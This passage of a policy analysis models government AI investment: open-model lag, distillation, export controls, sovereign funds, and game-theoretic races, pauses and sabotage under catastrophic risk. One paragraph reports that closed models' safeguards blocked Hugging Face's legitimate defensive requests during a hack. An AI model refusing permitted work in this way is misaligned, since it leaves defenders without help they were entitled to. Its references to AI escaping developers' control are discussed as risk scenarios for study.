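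Other measurements give longer lags, especially for hacking skills. *Open-weight models* collects estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models, published *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests, some with private questions.

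| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

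The gap between public and private tests may arise because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If so, the shorter lags on public tests understate how far behind open-weight models are. All these figures leave out models that companies use internally before release, so a government with early access to those models could have a longer lead than any of the figures indicate.

Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that one recommended set-up uses 64 or more specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A foreign ministry can afford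 the larger machines, but a student group probably can't.

None of this measures s. A Chinese model that trails an American one by three months may owe its progress to copying, published research or its developer's own engineers, and the lag doesn't show which. But a government can use the lag to estimate how long it can expect an advantage from a better general-purpose model to last. If that's three months, the government has to keep paying to renew the advantage, which should be worth buying mainly for uses where three months matter.

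### Copying, theft and movement of staff

Through distillation, a developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

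Some distillation needs much less data. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation also can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers who use it still need advanced chips.

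Distillation is legal and common, including among American companies. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, treats China's use of American models as free-riding. It would also look like free-riding in the contest model, because the follower gains from the leader's spending without sharing the cost.

Theft could transfer more capability than distillation because a thief who gets a model's parameters immediately has the whole model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to change how much expertise such a theft requires. But AI could also help developers protect themselves, and nobody knows yet which side will benefit more. Engineers who change jobs also bring years of experience of what failed, which may save their new employer more money than a stolen file would.

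Governments spread some of this technology deliberately. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, describes an American programme, launched in 2025, that promotes exports of complete AI systems to allies. China's Digital Silk Road has paid for data centres, AI laboratories and other digital infrastructure in developing countries since 2015. Exports bring in more customers to share the cost of development, and a country that has built its systems around one supplier is slow to switch. An exporting government therefore accepts that some of its technology will leak in return for money and influence.

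### What export controls and secrecy protect

Since 2018, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In the contest model, such controls raise the rival's cost per unit of capability. If that cost doubles in the equal contest, the rival's spending falls from 25 to 11.1 and the government's payoff rises from 25 to 44.4. The controls therefore benefit the government as long as lost sales, enforcement costs and foreign retaliation total less than 19.4 units.

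Leakage makes controls less valuable. If half of the government's investment strengthens the rival, doubling the rival's cost raises the government's payoff by 13.5, from 24 to 37.5. The rival pays more for what it builds itself but still copies the rest cheaply. The Reuters review makes the same point about distillation, which lets Chinese developers offset some of their chip shortage.

The best open-weight models still seem to depend partly on chips that Washington can restrict. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. This is one company's forecast for an extreme case.

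The harm export controls do to the country imposing them is harder to estimate. Its chip companies lose customers, which leaves them less money for research, and China gains a reason to subsidise its own chip industry. China has also restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, though it suspended several of its latest restrictions until November 2026. Chip controls may lower a rival's costs in the long run if they lead it to build a cheaper domestic supply.

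Keeping Chinese models out would do a different kind of harm, because American companies use them. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about research by the analyst firm RedMonk, covers companies that use OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Chinese models' share of those companies' usage rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. When the White House threatened bans and sanctions over alleged distillation later that month, Nvidia published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the weekend. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes what followed as a mix of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences by companies. By mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

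Secrecy directly reduces leakage, s. In the first table, cutting s from 0.5 to zero raises the government's payoff from 16.7 to 25. Secrecy may also raise the cost of each unit, because staff need security clearance and can't use outside services, but it is still worthwhile if that cost rises by less than about 40 percent. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the work, a drawback this calculation omits. That matters more for medical research than for a targeting system, whose users have good reasons to hide its weaknesses anyway.

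### Opponents at home

Opposition groups can use AI to translate leaflets, plan events, write speeches and search leaked documents for evidence of corruption. The police can use it to read what those groups write. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex asked two political scientists who study Chinese censorship, Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, which side would benefit more. Neither thought the technology alone would determine the answer. Both recalled earlier hopes for social media, which protesters used to organise and governments used to repress them.

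Roberts expects a cat-and-mouse game in which people learn what surveillance detects and change their behaviour. She adds that a ruler who relies on human informants must worry about their motives, and that a machine might reduce this problem. Pan doubts that cheaply produced text will persuade many people, because audiences have limited attention and every side can flood them with it. She is also unsure whether AI will make monitoring cheaper overall, because it gives monitors much more to read.

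For now, censorship is easier when most people get their answers from a few chatbots, because the state has only a few companies to control. China blocks ChatGPT, which leaves most users there with chatbots that follow the state's content rules. Pan once asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, and it deleted the conversation when Mao Zedong came up.

An open-weight model on a private computer is much harder to control. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware trailed the best models by a year or less. Opposition groups may therefore be about a year behind, while a foreign government with its own data centre is only a few months behind.

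We do not know whether governments respond to these gains by spending more, as the contest model predicts. The Chinese police bought more AI after local unrest, but nobody has tested whether they also buy more when opponents adopt AI. The evidence on opponents' use of AI is mostly expert judgement, which is much weaker than the procurement records available for the police.

Governments that fund AI can also end up supplying it to their critics. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a model on public supercomputers and released its parameters, data and code. Anyone can use it, including the government's opponents. Leaders who expect to lose elections occasionally and remain safe afterward can count wide use as a benefit of the project, while a ruler who expects prison after losing power would see the release as helping the opposition.

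### Why countries that cannot lead still invest

In the basic contest, a country facing a rival with far more money should spend nothing. Yet many countries with no prospect of matching the United States or China keep announcing AI programmes, partly because AI is useful anyway and partly because they are often competing with other countries instead. A medium-sized country is more likely to worry about a neighbour of its own size than about overtaking the United States.

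*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an Austrian analysis produced with the defence ministry, argues that there are two competitions. In the first, the United States and China are competing for the best models, the most computing power and global dominance. Other countries can get AI that is good enough for most strategic purposes without developing a leading model. Späth thinks many states waste money by entering the first competition when they should be learning to manage their dependence on foreign suppliers.

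A country can make military use of AI without leading the field, as Ukraine has. More than 200 companies there help make AI-powered drones, some of which can lock onto a target and keep following it when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Späth reports that in April 2026 the Ukrainian army captured an enemy position using only uncrewed machines. These systems depend more on battlefield experience and cheap hardware than on having the world's best language model.

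His account of the first competition is less convincing. He describes the contest between the United States and China as winner-takes-all, but also says that open models regularly catch up with the frontier within months. If open models help Austria catch up, they also help China, and a lead of a few months is worth much less than permanent dominance. He adds, however, that open models may stop catching up if companies get better at protecting their own models.

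*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly advises middle powers to compete at adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. Even adoption requires some public investment, because a government that employs nobody who understands AI will struggle to test a foreign product, negotiate its price or use research that other countries publish.

### Building, renting or waiting

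A government that wants AI can build its own system, rent one from a supplier or wait for a cheaper version. Renting is usually cheaper than building, but the supplier might withdraw its service. Suppose renting costs 40 a year, building costs 100 a year, and losing access would do 300 worth of damage. Building is then worth the extra 60 only if it lowers the yearly risk of losing access by more than 20 percentage points. A government data centre that still depends on foreign chips and software might lower the risk by only 5 points, which is worth 15 a year.

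A supplier can also fail a customer without any political dispute. When hackers attacked the American AI company Hugging Face, it tried to use closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests, according to @IT. The company defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model.

The value of waiting to buy an AI system depends on how long open-weight models take to match it. Suppose a system brings benefits worth 10 a month and costs 100 now, but will cost 50 once an open-weight model can do the same job. Waiting is worthwhile if this lag is under five months, because the 50 saved then exceeds the benefits lost. With the lags measured in 2026, a government facing these hypothetical costs would wait about three months for office software but buy its defences against hackers immediately, because the lag there is longer than five months.

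A government that waits must also trust companies to keep releasing models it can use. It can keep the models it has already downloaded, but it has no right to future ones. @IT reports that Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, that Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest model, and that the American company Meta has moved from open models to a closed one.

Britain and Canada have chosen different mixtures. The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a start-up. It also offers fast visas for staff and up to a million graphics-chip hours of computing, equivalent to about 114 chips running continuously for a year. That is enough to run a large open-weight model or train a specialised one, but far too little to compete with the leading companies. The whole fund is less than a thousandth of the roughly $800 billion that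 the largest American technology firms were expected to invest in 2026. Its priorities suit that scale, since they include new chip designs, health and the testing of AI systems as well as new kinds of model.

Canada mainly helps companies rent computing power. Stan (2026), in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*, reports that the country's AI Compute Access Fund has grown from C$300 million to C$1 billion and now pays a larger subsidy to firms that use Canadian-owned computing. The first phase awarded more than C$118 million to 89 firms, or about C$1.3 million each. Canada has also promised 500 megawatts of government AI computing and backed a funding round for the Canadian AI company Cohere.

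Both funds may strengthen domestic industry, but neither automatically gives the government AI it can use in a crisis. A start-up can move abroad or be sold to a foreign company, and a subsidised firm has no duty to serve the army. Canada's own computing would come closer to public AI capability as defined here, though it would probably still run on imported chips.

The World Bank chapter argues that sovereign AI is expensive and often fails to deliver independence. A domestic data centre may still need foreign hardware, and if a foreign company runs it, courts in that company's home country may be able to demand the data. The government also takes on political risks. Residents have objected to data centres in Johor, a fast-growing hub in Malaysia, and in Brazil and Mexico. A private developer can move its project to another country, but a government that has promised national computing cannot.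 If every country builds separately, each loses the savings from large shared markets, which makes the next country's attempt even more expensive.

The chapter is about developing countries, so its argument about cost applies less strongly to Britain and Canada. Späth applies the argument about independence to nearly every country, because he thinks only the United States and China could realistically secure every part of the supply chain. Both the chapter and Späth recommend partial measures, such as using several suppliers. The World Bank also recommends open-weight models and joint bargaining with other countries. In the renting example, a second supplier that cut the risk of losing access from 20 percent to 5 percent would be worth up to 45 a year. That is less than the extra cost of building but probably more than the cost of a standby contract.

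## Races between states when AI endangers both sides

So far, a government that lost an AI contest lost only its money and its stake. But AI might also cause a disaster that harms both sides, for example if a powerful system escaped its developers' control. Hurrying could make such a disaster more likely. Whether this fear reduces investment depends on what a government thinks holding back would achieve. If holding back would make the disaster less likely, the government has a reason to spend less. If its rival would build the same dangerous system anyway, the government may lose the prize without reducing the danger.

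The basic contest can be extended to include a danger that grows with spending. Suppose each unit that either side buys adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would do 500 in harm to each side. For the government buying it, a unit then has a price of 1 and adds 0.5 in expected harm to itself. With equal stakes of 100, each side spends 100/(4 × 1.5) = 16.7, down from 25 without the danger. Each still spends too much, because it ignores the 0.5 in expected harm that each unit does to the other side. If both governments counted the harm to both countries, each would spend 12.5.

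*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; journal article 2016) presented the first formal model of a dangerous AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The paper found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other.

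*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose whether to use a technology before learning how to limit its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is capable, it may use the technology before catching up.

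### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are close to having AGI. Each can deploy it or wait. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Their payoffs are:

leader = (1 − f)pG − (1 − p)D − I

follower = fpG − (1 − p)D

G is the value of AGI that stays under control, and f is the follower's share of that value. The probability that AGI stays under control is p, which rises with the time spent on safety research. D is the loss each state would suffer in a disaster, and I is the cost of deployment.

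Suppose an AI deployment has an 80% chance of going safely. The leader invests 10 and gains 30 if it goes safely, while the follower invests and gains nothing. If it goes wrong, each state loses 100. The leader's expected payoff is 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and the follower's is −20. Both states expect to lose, but the leader loses less, so a state that expects its rival to deploy will try to go first.

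The expected cost of disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same for both, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever G exceeds I/((1 − 2f)p), which is 12.5 here. But deployment gives the leader a positive payoff only if G exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − f)p), which is 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the cost of disaster rises from 100 to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5. A worse disaster makes the race more foolish without slowing it down. (With f at zero, these formulas give a suicide region for any positive D. The condition printed in Tan's proof is different and doesn't follow from them.)

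This result depends on Tan's assumption that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. If neither state deploys, both get zero, which is better than −6, so a state that was sure its rival would wait should wait too. Tan contrasts his model with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who examine the choice before a race begins and find that cooperation can be stable once the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of getting it first. His comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same assumption about the rival. A state that doesn't launch a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war does deter it.

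The suicide region therefore shows that mistrust can lead states to race, but doesn't prove that they must. Waiting would also make AGI safer. If more research raised p from 80% to 96%, the leader's payoff in the example would rise from −6 to 14.8.

Overconfidence makes matters worse. If a state thinks its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70% safe, following has a payoff of −30, so the state would rather deploy than wait even if AGI were worth almost nothing to it. The more such a state fears disaster, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited accident that convinces governments of the danger, could speed up the race.

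Tan suggests sharing the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40% of it would remove the incentive to rush deployment until G reached 62.5, the point at which the two states together start to gain from AGI. But a winner with overwhelming power would have little reason to share, just as Acemoglu and Robinson's citizens could not be relied on to compensate a ruler who had lost office. Tan's other remedy is a deposit worth twice D, which a state would forfeit if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. He concedes that nobody could afford a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe. There is also no regulator with the authority to collect one from the United States and China.

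The model covers the deployment of a finished system, so it doesn't directly show how much a government should spend on building one. But a government that expects to face this situation has a reason to invest now in being able to deploy first. Companies can face a similar trap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

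### When a pause is in a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, and pausing. Pausing means slowing down to be as safe as possible, so a state that pauses can still win by getting superintelligence first. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a disaster. The chance of disaster is 15% if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing state wins.

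The next table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states when the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and technological uncertainty is low. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

| Cost of disaster (C) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
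| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Yet both would prefer a mutual pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma that people often have in mind when they call an AI race inevitable. When C is 5, each state should do what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. When C is 10, a state should pause even if its rival races.

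A mutual pause can last if governments think a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A government would pause alone only if it thought the disaster would be at least 8.9 times as bad.

The incentives change when one state is ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C exceeds about 1, the frontrunner should pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard should still race until C reaches about 3.7, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. So when C is between about 1 and 3.7, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

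Both a smaller prize and a less predictable technology make pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If the loser gets nothing and technological uncertainty is twice as high, the thresholds fall instead to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing improves a state's chances less.

The model's assumptions favor pausing, which removes all the danger and has no drawback for a state except lost speed. Each state also chooses only once, although a real government could break its promise later. As evidence that governments increasingly fear a disaster, the paper cites opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have since created. These show concern, but not that any government puts C above 1.6. Two of the paper's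 seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

### Pacing AI to match safety research

Instead of racing or pausing, a developer could go as fast as safety research allows. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study this option for two profit-maximising companies. Each chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. There is no danger while the best AI stays within the limits of safety knowledge, but beyond them a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time.

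At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how that risk compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

For example, suppose a company's own progress adds 20% a year to its profits, its rival's progress subtracts 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year, compared with 5% if they pace AI to match safety. Racing together is therefore worthwhile only if the annual risk is below 5%, in which case the companies can't sustain permanent pacing.

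A company that slows down alone gives up more than one whose rival slows down too. It loses half of the 20% growth from its own progress, while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down against a rival that always races is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, both companies do better if both pace, but they can keep racing because neither wants to slow down alone. Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium but perpetual racing is not.

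Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, because the companies would lose less growth by pacing. A government that wants a slower race could therefore help by funding safety research, even if it can't control anyone's speed.

Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. In another version of the model, a company sees its rival's new capabilities only after a delay, when the rival deploys them. Each company paces as long as the other seems to, and races once it detects cheating. A longer delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead before the other responds. With the figures above, a discount rate of 15% and an annual risk of 5.5%, pacing lasts only if the delay is no more than about a year. At a risk of 7%, it can last with delays of up to 4.7 years, because cheating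 is also more dangerous for the company that cheats. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, similarly finds that fast monitoring limits how far a race can go. If one company stops for good, its rival soon learns of it and can stop too, so the rival gains only a small lead by continuing longer.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some differences between states and companies would favour pacing. The companies count only their lost profits, whereas a government should also care about its citizens' lives. Military power also depends more on relative position than profit does, so two states gain less from advancing together. If a rival's progress causes a loss of 19% instead of 10% in the example, the lower cutoff drops from 5% to 0.5%, but the upper one stays at 10%. States would then have much more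 to gain from slowing down together, but slowing down alone would be no easier.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for states than for companies. A company eventually has to release its best models to earn money from them, and its rivals can then see what they do, whereas an army can keep its most capable system hidden for as long as it likes.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause between two countries that might cheat. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances. That source of progress disappears as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The leader therefore has some time to detect cheating and restart its own programme.

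The time a cheating follower would need to catch up shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. After two years, it would be 5.7 months. The shorter the warning, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating, and in the example monitoring stops being worth the cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

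These dates come from an invented scenario and aren't forecasts. The scenario still matters for public budgets because a pause that stops governments from training stronger models but lets them keep buying chips gets weaker every month.

### An experiment with people who fell behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave when the fast option is risky. They recruited participants online and had each one run an imaginary company, choosing between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

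Safe development moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival who played Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk depended on how often the winner had played Unsafe. For a winner who had always done so, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

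Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time after the first round. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a comparison between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64% of the time. Players' risk-taking in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race.

The result about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely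 to choose Unsafe again.

The rival's behaviour predicted unsafe choices better than falling behind did. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were in an average position, seeing the rival choose Unsafe multiplied the odds of switching to Unsafe by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a reckless rival than that falling behind makes them reckless.

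The effect of falling behind, if it is real, is consistent with the basic contest, in which a laggard facing a stronger rival spends less. Spending in that contest costs money whether or not it brings victory. In the experiment, by contrast, Unsafe development earned players extra immediately, and only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, so someone far behind had little to lose by taking risks. The laggard in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gambles for a similar reason. A government that is behind might therefore cut its total AI budget while moving what remains from safety to speed.

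The experiment can't show how people treat a shared danger, because one player's Unsafe choices never put the other at risk of a setback. The players also had only a few pounds at stake and answered to nobody, unlike a cabinet deciding whether to fund a weapons programme.

### Does racing serve a state's interest?

The usual case for racing is that the winner would gain a lasting advantage and that the rival won't stop. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival depends on the outcome (quoted in a summary of the paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that he also called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful".

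The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar argument against the call for a ban on superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the institute pointed out that soon after the call, the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute concluded that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The table above supports this argument against pausing alone. When C is 5, a state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.43, compared with −0.33 if it races too. But a mutual pause gives both states 0.50, so the argument doesn't count against offering one.

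Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is in nobody's interest. They think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits of winning a race at much less risk. In *The Manhattan Trap*, as summarised in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race increases the danger of both great-power war and loss of control, and that mutual restraint is therefore the only sound strategy.

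If the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it before it finished. That is a problem for people who favour racing because they expect AI to be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. If AI is less decisive than that, states have less reason to attack a rival to stop it, but also less reason to race at the expense of safety.

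Governments may also race because they misjudge each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. They illustrate this with the race for the first atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb, but late in the war the Allies discovered that Germany was nowhere near building one. Better intelligence could therefore slow a race between unequal states, though it might intensify one between states that learn they are evenly matched.

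The case for racing seems to be a sound objection to one state stopping alone, but a weak one to limits that both sides could verify. However, no such limits exist. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, as Gan notes in his study of competing companies. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the companies down.

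### How sabotage changes the return on investment

A state that fears losing the race could attack its rival's AI programme instead of expanding its own. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals for the United States and China to sustain cooperation by each threatening to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres if it races ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a reply by Wildeford and Delaney titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

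In the basic contest, the threat of sabotage makes investment less attractive. Suppose there is a probability q that the rival will wreck the government's AI before it is of any use. The best response becomes

x = √((1 − q)Vy/c) − y

When V = 100, c = 1 and a rival spends 25, a 36% chance of sabotage cuts the government's spending from 25 to 15 and its expected payoff from 25 to 9.

But the government can also pay for protection, by burying its data centres, spreading them out or guarding them better. If 10 units of protection removed the threat completely, the government would gain by buying them and then spending 25 on AI as before. Its total budget would be 35, 10 more than without the threat, for the same amount of AI. The threat of sabotage therefore reduces spending only if protection is expensive or doesn't work.

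The timing of a threatened attack also matters. If a rival will attack any large AI programme, a government has less reason to start one. If the rival will attack only when the government is about to pull far ahead, the government can still safely invest enough to keep level. The second threat comes closer to what supporters of deterrence want, but it requires each side to know how advanced the other's AI is and both to agree on what counts as too far ahead.

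### Credible restraint

A government could also calm its rivals by convincing them that losing wouldn't be so bad. This lowers their stake in the contest model, where halving a rival's stake helps the government exactly as much as doubling the rival's costs through export controls. If both sides could give such assurances and both stakes fell from 100 to 50, each would spend 12.5 instead of 25.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a country with powerful AI could make a promise of restraint believable. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. This would reassure other countries only if the system reliably followed the document, which current training methods sometimes fail to ensure. Those countries would also need a way to check that the government was using the system it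 had described, and this still poses several unsolved technical problems.

A laggard's promise of restraint may be easier to believe if the leader gives something up in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't making weapons. The deal can be self-enforcing because each side loses by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

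Such agreements need public money too. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments start tracking AI chips, invest in ways to monitor them and learn more about what the leading systems can do, so that they could restrain AI later if they had to. A government that wants to slow the race might therefore spend more on inspectors and monitoring equipment and less on training models. It would also learn from the same equipment how fast its rivals were moving, which is useful even if no agreement follows.

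*The Closing Window* also suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are. That would help inspectors, but it would also give a saboteur a list of targets. Gan cites earlier research arguing that arms control is rare because the openness that proves a country is keeping its word can also make that country easier to attack. His own model counts the resources that monitoring uses but not this risk, so it may overstate how long a pause could last.

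## Whether foreign threats raise public technology spending

In the contest model, a stronger foreign rival can make a government spend more or give up. AI budgets are too new and poorly recorded to show which response is more common, but governments have bought technology while facing foreign threats for centuries.

### War and the capacity to tax

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1985 that war built the European state. Between the early modern period and the nineteenth century, rulers needed soldiers, ships and guns to win wars, and they had to raise the money from people who didn't want to pay. That took tax collectors, written records and a central administration, much of which outlasted the wars.

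If he was right, a foreign threat raises this year's budget and also makes the next contest cheaper to fund, because the government will already have a working tax office. In the contest model, this means a lower cost per unit of spending, c.

Wang (2025), in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, lists the main objections to Tilly's theory of state-building. Scholars of Latin America, Africa and the Middle East say the theory fits Europe better than the regions they study. Latin American governments, for example, paid for many of their nineteenth-century wars with loans and customs duties, so the wars left them in debt and did not lead them to set up tax offices. Other critics say that Tilly neglects other causes of state-building, such as trade and the example of the medieval church.

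Tilly's argument is also partly about which states survived. If the threatened states that failed to invest disappeared, those that remained would all be states that had invested, even if no ruler ever changed a budget out of fear. Conquest is much rarer now, so a government that responds weakly to a threat can survive for decades.

### Creative insecurity

In *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (2018), the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor argues that countries innovate more when threats from abroad outweigh tensions at home, a thesis he calls "creative insecurity". New technology moves wealth and power from some people to others, and "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation", as he said in a feature quoted by Georgia Tech, his university. A foreign threat gives a government a reason to overrule them, because innovation helps a country make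 its own weapons and earn the foreign currency that pays for imported food, fuel and arms.

Foreign threats also influence the ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but in Taylor's account anyone who expects to lose from new technology may resist it, not only the ruler.

Taylor measures innovation by patents per person, giving more weight to patents that later patents often cite. He scores each country's balance of threats from 1 (mostly domestic) to 5 (mostly foreign). Few strikes, low inequality, heavy dependence on imported food and energy, and a long recent history of foreign conflict raise the score. A recent civil war or a military dictatorship that opposes new technology lowers it.

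He classes Finland, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan as rapid innovators, and all five have lived beside larger or hostile neighbours. As evidence that good domestic institutions are not enough, he lists 20 strong, long-lived democracies, from India to Norway, that did not become leading innovators. His four main cases against the institutional explanation are Taiwan, Israel, Ireland and Mexico.

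The statistical support is modest. Taylor finds that countries facing more serious foreign conflict from 1975 to 1995 tended to innovate more, but none of the correlations exceeds 0.35. A correlation of that size accounts for about an eighth of the differences in innovation between countries.

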